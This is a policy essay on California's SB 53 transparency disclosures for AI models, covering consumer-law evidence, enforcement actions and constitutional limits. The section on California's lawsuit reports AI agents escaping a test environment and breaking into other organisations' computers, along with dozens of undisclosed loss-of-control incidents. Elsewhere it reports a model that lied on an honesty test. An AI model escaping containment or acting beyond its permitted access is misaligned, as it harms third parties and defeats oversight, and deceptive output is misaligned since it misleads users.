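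*Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that the clearest version of the policy told respondents the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Respondents who saw it said they were satisfied with the policy, as did those who saw a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so he and his fellow researcher circulated their design and predictions to colleagues before collecting any data. This makes it harder to attribute the result to his earlier view.

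Some people ignore the wording of a policy even after reading it. The same article describes an experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler in which 1,441 Americans read excerpts from either vague older versions of Google's and Facebook's privacy policies or newer, explicit ones. There was evidence that they read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference, and both groups thought they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive. Developers that replace "general-purpose tasks" with a precise list of uses may likewise not change what many consumers think they have agreed to.

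*The Failure of Transparency* (Ben-Shahar, 2017), a testimony to Congress, concludes that disclosure rules are "entirely ineffective" and have failed in every area of consumer protection. Ben-Shahar's experiments support a strong claim about privacy notices, but "entirely" is an overstatement, because disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade worked, and so have some disclosures about restaurants.

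Terms can also harm people who never read them. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of consumers who had been deceived into signing contracts. Clauses they had not read when they signed still had a significant detrimental effect on them once they discovered the deception. A user with a valid complaint about a chatbot might similarly give up when the developer points to an exclusion in its terms, even if a court would not enforce it.

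### A letter in the restaurant window

For years, supporters of disclosure had a strong counterexample in Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards. The county began issuing a card after each hygiene inspection in January 1998, following a television report that used hidden cameras to show dirty kitchens. Many of its cities required restaurants to display the card in the window. The county had long inspected restaurants, but customers had not seen the results in this form.

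*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. If these findings are right, every step in the chain worked, including the last, in which restaurants responded by cleaning their kitchens.

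Higher scores alone didn't prove that the kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital figure, which showed a fall in illness, to argue that the improvement was real.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the fall in illness in Los Angeles can't be attributed to the grades. When they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they saw that a major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grades began, and that illness then fell across the region. The original method showed nearly identical "effects" in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

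They also found a fault in the statistical model, which assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original model gives a reduction of about 24%. Allowing the two kinds of illness to follow separate trends changes the estimate to a 2% increase, which is effectively zero.

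In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result for Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. They acknowledged that the decline is not statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared only with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of the grades may have spilled over into neighbouring counties. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for regional spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, and Ho and colleagues have the better argument.

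Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 paper, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding still suggests that diners noticed the grades and acted on them. But without the hospital data, it is much less clear whether inspection scores improved because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient.

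Research on the review site Yelp also suggests that diners respond to hygiene scores. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with Yelp and the city of San Francisco to post the scores on restaurants' pages. According to an earlier conference abstract of the paper, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants then cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to earn a second one, so some owners apparently responded too.

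### Why the window works better than the system card

The restaurant grade has several advantages that a transparency report lacks.

| | Hygiene grade | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Where people see it | At the door, while deciding whether to go in | On the developer's website, often inside a long document |
| Who decides what it says | A county inspector | The developer |
| Format | One letter, easy to compare | Mostly the developer's own words |
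| Bad news | A low grade is obvious | No clear duty to name unsuitable uses |
| Alternatives | Often another restaurant nearby | Other models, but often no choice within a given product |

Placement is the easiest of these to fix. On Yelp, the first response was limited partly because the scores had little space and users had to click to see the full history, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media*. The alert appeared without a click. A health chatbot could explain its limits when someone uploads a blood test, which is when the information is relevant. California doesn't require this, but the Act allows it.

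Developers would also need to be selective. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers could enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they disclosed them in a standard warning box, with the most important first and anything consumers already expect left out. For a usage policy, the box would omit the ban on building weapons, which users expect, and include a rule that a lawyer must check any legal advice. This seems sensible, but in Ben-Shahar's privacy experiments even a simple warning box left people's behaviour unchanged.

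A single letter grade would be too crude to describe a model's intended uses. A model might be excellent at summarising medical research and poor at interpreting symptoms, and a "B for medicine" would mislead people about both. *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure* examines how even Yelp's simplified hygiene scores, which measure something much narrower, can confuse people.

Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep disclosures out of sight. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) describes a field experiment in which a prominent privacy notice could drive customers away, even when it emphasised how well the company protected them. Such notices make people wonder what they need protection from, much as bulletproof glass in a house makes a visitor worry about the neighbourhood. The notices did help when customers already had a reason to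 be distrustful, as many people do with AI.

The contact entry depends much less on users reading it before they use a model. People look for it after something has gone wrong, so it can be useful even if only one user in 10,000 ever sees it. The low response rates of many contact channels are a bigger worry.

### Readers with more at stake

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is probably right not to read the usage policy. Ben-Shahar cites an estimate that a typical person would need 76 full days a year to read the privacy notices they receive. The average user has little to gain from reading another document and can't negotiate its terms.

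Downstream developers have far more to gain from reading the disclosures. A start-up that breaks a rule can lose access to the model its whole product depends on, so an hour spent reading the usage policy is worthwhile. It also has staff who can understand test results and run their own tests. The GitHub evidence suggests that many programmers don't make this effort, but many of those projects are presumably hobby or student work, with no customers or legal staff. A company selling software to banks is likely to be more careful.

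Corporate buyers should be the best audience for these disclosures, because one purchasing department chooses for thousands of employees. If it learns that a model is unreliable in Hindi, it can keep the model out of the Delhi office without anyone there having to read a system card. But there seems to be no good evidence on how often companies consult these documents before buying, or whether doing so changes what they buy. The public report probably matters most to medium-sized companies, which have technical staff but less bargaining power than large or government customers.

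The purchasing department still has to pass on what it learns to the people using the model. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, 54% of respondents said their employer had no policy on generative AI tools or that they didn't know of one. Where employers had rules, some of the most common were about protecting data. 47 people said they had to anonymise what they typed into ChatGPT, while only 12 said they needed training before using it.

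The readers who influence a developer may not be its customers. Very few ChatGPT users have probably read the excerpts from OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense, but the critics who did got the wording changed. That dispute was unusually prominent, however, and journalists are unlikely to examine an ordinary list of intended uses as closely unless something has already gone wrong.

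## How regulators, public buyers and courts have used the disclosures

No regulator appears to have brought a case over a missing contact channel, a vague intended-use statement or an incomplete list of restrictions. In 2026, officials and watchdogs used developers' published statements against them, but these were mostly safety promises, advertising and technical reports. The main exception is that US agencies now have to ask for usage policies when they buy language models.

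| Episode | Published statements involved | One of the three disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| A watchdog's allegations against OpenAI, February and September 2026 | Safety frameworks and the risk sections of system cards | No |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Assurances about testing and monitoring | Not in the main allegations |
| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, June 2026 | Advertising, safety claims and a technical report | Terms of use, in a minor role |
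| The US budget office's purchasing memo, December 2025 | Usage policies, model documentation and a feedback mechanism | Yes |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta*, settled in February 2025 | Social networks' terms, contact details and content reports | Close equivalents |

### Allegations over safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first prominent allegation under it, accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", a level at which its framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign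 of those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI based its assessment of the model on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

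Both sides used the system card as evidence. OpenAI had explained its reading of the framework there. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points to a conflict in the card. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it had clarified the framework before releasing the model. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

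The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for legal purposes. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), this framework commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover loss of control.

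The September allegation is much easier to check, because a reader only has to look for the tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, but California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Anyone could check the three disclosures in the same way. No one seems to have filed a public complaint about them, probably because a missing email address matters much less than a missing risk assessment.

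Two of Gallagher's other examples are more relevant to the three disclosures. In the first, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing risk evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. Gallagher treats this as a problem under Google's safety framework. If the suspicion is right, Google may also have been required to publish a transparency report, with all seven entries, when it updated Deep Think.

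The other example predates SB 53. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Here the intended use did affect how a safety rule was applied, but to the developer's advantage. If regulators accept that argument, developers will have a reason to describe the intended uses of their riskier models narrowly.

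### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

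On November 16, Bonta sued over AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI says it learned of this only when one of those organisations told it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The cover lists the laws the office is suing under, and SB 53's penalty section is not among them. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case indirectly, as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

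The main allegations cite OpenAI's published statements about safety. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate and failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also objects to what OpenAI left out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

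The three disclosures could hardly have played a larger part, because the models were experimental and OpenAI probably did not yet have to publish a transparency report for them. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state also said the July incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A general consumer law doesn't have these gaps, since it covers misleading business statements about any model at any stage.

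The investigation also shows that regulators can learn little from published documents. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In August, 15 other states jointly demanded information directly from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). A system card can help officials choose what to ask, but the facts that decide a case like this are in logs and internal messages.

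OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards with more isolated test environments and additional monitoring. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

### How a published statement becomes evidence

Under the FTC's 1983 deception policy, a company breaks the law if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. When a company makes an objective claim about its product, it implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim.

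The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned a model's advertised use. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate and said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, and that independent tests on general text put its accuracy at 53%, little better than chance. Workado settled under an order that bars it from claiming that its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence, and that required it to notify customers.

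In effect, Workado had described a narrow model as suitable for everyone. An intended-use statement can mislead in the same way. If a developer says it designed a model for "professional workflows", a customer may reasonably infer that the developer has some evidence the model does such work well. xAI used that phrase in a model card that also reported a poor result on a banking test, which would help it answer a claim that the phrase was misleading.

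The other two disclosures can also become evidence. If a developer lists a contact address and says it takes every report seriously, investigators can check its mailbox to see whether it does. Although a ban on a particular use can't itself be false, a developer makes a factual claim when it says it enforces the ban with monitoring, and arguably when it presents the ban as applying to everyone while privately exempting a customer.

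Developers cannot rely entirely on the defence that hardly anyone reads these documents. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, and it has brought cases over privacy policies since 1998, when it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misusing members' personal details. A developer could still argue that no ordinary consumer saw a sentence on page 11 of a system card, but that argument is weaker if the reader is a company that studied the card before buying the model.

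Florida's suit against OpenAI uses a similar definition of deception and covers a wider range of statements. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, posts about managing health care, and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". It alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

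OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat the output as their only source of truth. But the FTC has long held that accurate small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, and a Florida court could take the same view. The terms play only a small part in the state's case. In a separate claim of unconscionable conduct, Florida argues that OpenAI offers consumers take-it-or-leave-it terms that give them no reasonable chance to understand how the product works.

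Florida also uses a candid disclosure against OpenAI. The company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 said the model might respond to unsafe requests with undesirable content, such as advice on committing crimes. The Florida Attorney General cites this as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*.

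In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of nonprofits quotes warnings by the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous. One quotation comes from Anthropic's securities filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

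These nonprofits must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can meet the test by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice. The state does not need to show any loss, or that anyone relied on a statement.

The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty of $2,500 is small for a frontier developer, but it applies to every violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted individual deceptive communications as violations, including the instructions for use that came with the devices. A false intended-use statement that reached hundreds of thousands of customers could in theory cost more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, though a judge would have a lot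 of discretion over how many violations to count.

Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague as well as accurate. Nobody can easily prove that a model was not "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges". A precise statement, such as "tested on notes about adult patients", is far easier to disprove. SB 53 doesn't correct this incentive to be vague, because it sets no standard for how detailed the disclosures must be.

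Gallagher describes a comparable response to SB 53's rules on frameworks. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a thinner framework for legal compliance and kept its more detailed safety policy as a voluntary document. Under general consumer law, the detailed policy can still be evidence if Anthropic misdescribes what it does, so separating the two documents is less effective than it looks.

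### Europe

The European Commission's AI Office has not announced a penalty over the documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act requires. Its power to impose fines dates only from August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to document models they put on the market before August 2025.

The lack of a penalty is weak evidence about whether officials read the files. The Commission can request a developer's documentation without announcing it, and a developer that receives an awkward question has a strong incentive to revise the file quietly. Outsiders would learn of this only if the Commission opened formal proceedings or published a decision.

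In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek committed to clearer and more immediate warnings. The authority used ordinary consumer law and did not need the AI Act. The case changed what users see on the screen, and it concerned a warning about a model's limits, which is close to an intended-use statement.

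### Public buyers

The US government requires some of these disclosures from companies that sell it language models. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies spend money, issued memo M-26-04 to carry out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". The order allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

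For each purchase of a language model, the memo tells agencies to obtain at least four things:

- the usage policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for the people who will use the model
- a way for those people to send feedback, in particular about outputs that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more if needed, such as information on the model's training, bias test results and any changes a reseller has made. OMB discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. It gave them until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.

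OMB's requirements overlap considerably with SB 53's but serve a different purpose. SB 53 is meant to let anyone contact the developer about anything, while OMB mainly wants federal employees to report political bias and falsehoods. OMB also has more leverage, because an agency can refuse to buy a poorly documented model and can write the feedback mechanism into the contract. If the contact information California requires is missing, a member of the public can only complain to the Attorney General.

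Good evidence that agencies use the documents is hard to find. No agency seems to have published an example of choosing or rejecting a model because of its usage policy or system card. An agency could easily file the documents as a formality. But if it learned from them that a model's safeguards work poorly in Spanish and bought something else, the public would be unlikely to hear about it.

There is better evidence that the government pays attention to restrictions it dislikes. In March 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a clause for AI purchases. It would require suppliers to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose, and the systems could not refuse work because of the developer's discretionary policies. An agency would still collect the usage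 policy, but many of the restrictions in it would no longer bind the agency.

The developer's transparency report might not mention that exemption. Agencies could remedy this simply by publishing the usage policy together with any contract terms that override it, except where secrecy is necessary.

### What courts let a state compel

The closest precedent for SB 53's entries is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case about California's 2022 social media law, AB 587. The law required each large social media company to post its terms of service, along with contact information for questions about them, an explanation of how to report rule-breaking content, and the company's commitments on response times. Each company also had to send the Attorney General reports twice a year, which the state would publish.

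X Corp., which owns the social network X, objected most strongly to the parts of those reports that covered hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Companies had to state whether their terms defined these categories, supply any definitions, describe their policies on each category and give figures on the content they had acted against.

A district court refused to block the law, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with X Corp. on these provisions. It reasoned that the reports would force a company to describe its practices in categories chosen by the state, and therefore to take a position on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. The court treated this as political speech rather than commercial information, applied the strictest constitutional test, and found that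 the provisions would likely fail it. It did not object to the duties to post the terms and contact details.

California settled in February 2025. It accepted that the contested reporting provisions were unconstitutional, agreed not to enforce them, and paid about $345,000 towards X Corp.'s legal costs. The rest of AB 587 remains in force, including the duties to post terms of service and contact information. Companies must also send the state their current terms and explain in general how they enforce them. AB 587's contact rule is stricter than SB 53's in one respect, because a company must publish its commitments on response times when users report content.

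The distinction comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state can require a business to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. A company loses little freedom by having to state a fact about its own product, and its customers can check the fact.

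Governments have a harder time compelling a company to publish an evaluation, because the company may disagree with it. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators that had studied the chemical did not share the view behind the warning. In 2024, it blocked a rule requiring online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, because the rule would have made them give opinions about which content is harmful.

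Most of SB 53's entries are on the safe side of this line. A contact address is a fact. So is a list of restrictions, because the state asks only for rules that the developer has already made and doesn't say what they should cover. If California instead made developers explain how their usage policies treat disinformation, it would come close to the provisions it lost in *X Corp.*

An intended-use statement is also mainly factual. California supplies no categories and does not ask whether the developer's purpose is good. The statement doesn't become an opinion on a political question just because someone disputes its truth, as the FDA might dispute a chatbot maker's claim that its product is not for diagnosis.

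A duty to name unsuitable uses would be more open to challenge, because deciding what is "unsuitable" requires judgment. Lawmakers who want that information would be safer asking for test results, such as the share of Welsh medical leaflets that a model translated correctly. The summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers must publish are probably the part of the transparency report most open to challenge, although they concern the developer's product and its assessments under its own framework.

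xAI's lawsuit over another California law could change the test itself. AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI sued in the last days of 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its property without compensation and compels it to speak.

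Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, doubts both arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to show that a summary must reveal valuable secrets. xAI also wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to rules that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would put SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many ordinary health and financial disclosures in doubt.

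In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge to it continued. xAI's trade-secrets argument would be much weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact secrets from their transparency reports. Its free-speech argument is more relevant, because AB 2013 requires a developer to explain how its data sets further the system's intended purpose. A broad win for xAI would therefore apply to at least one compelled statement about what a model is for.

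Even then, SB 53's entries would have a reasonable chance of surviving. Courts usually judge ordinary limits on commercial speech by an intermediate test, under which a rule must directly advance a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. California could easily defend the contact entry, since it takes one line and helps people report harm. It would have more trouble showing that an entry like "available for general use" advances any public interest.
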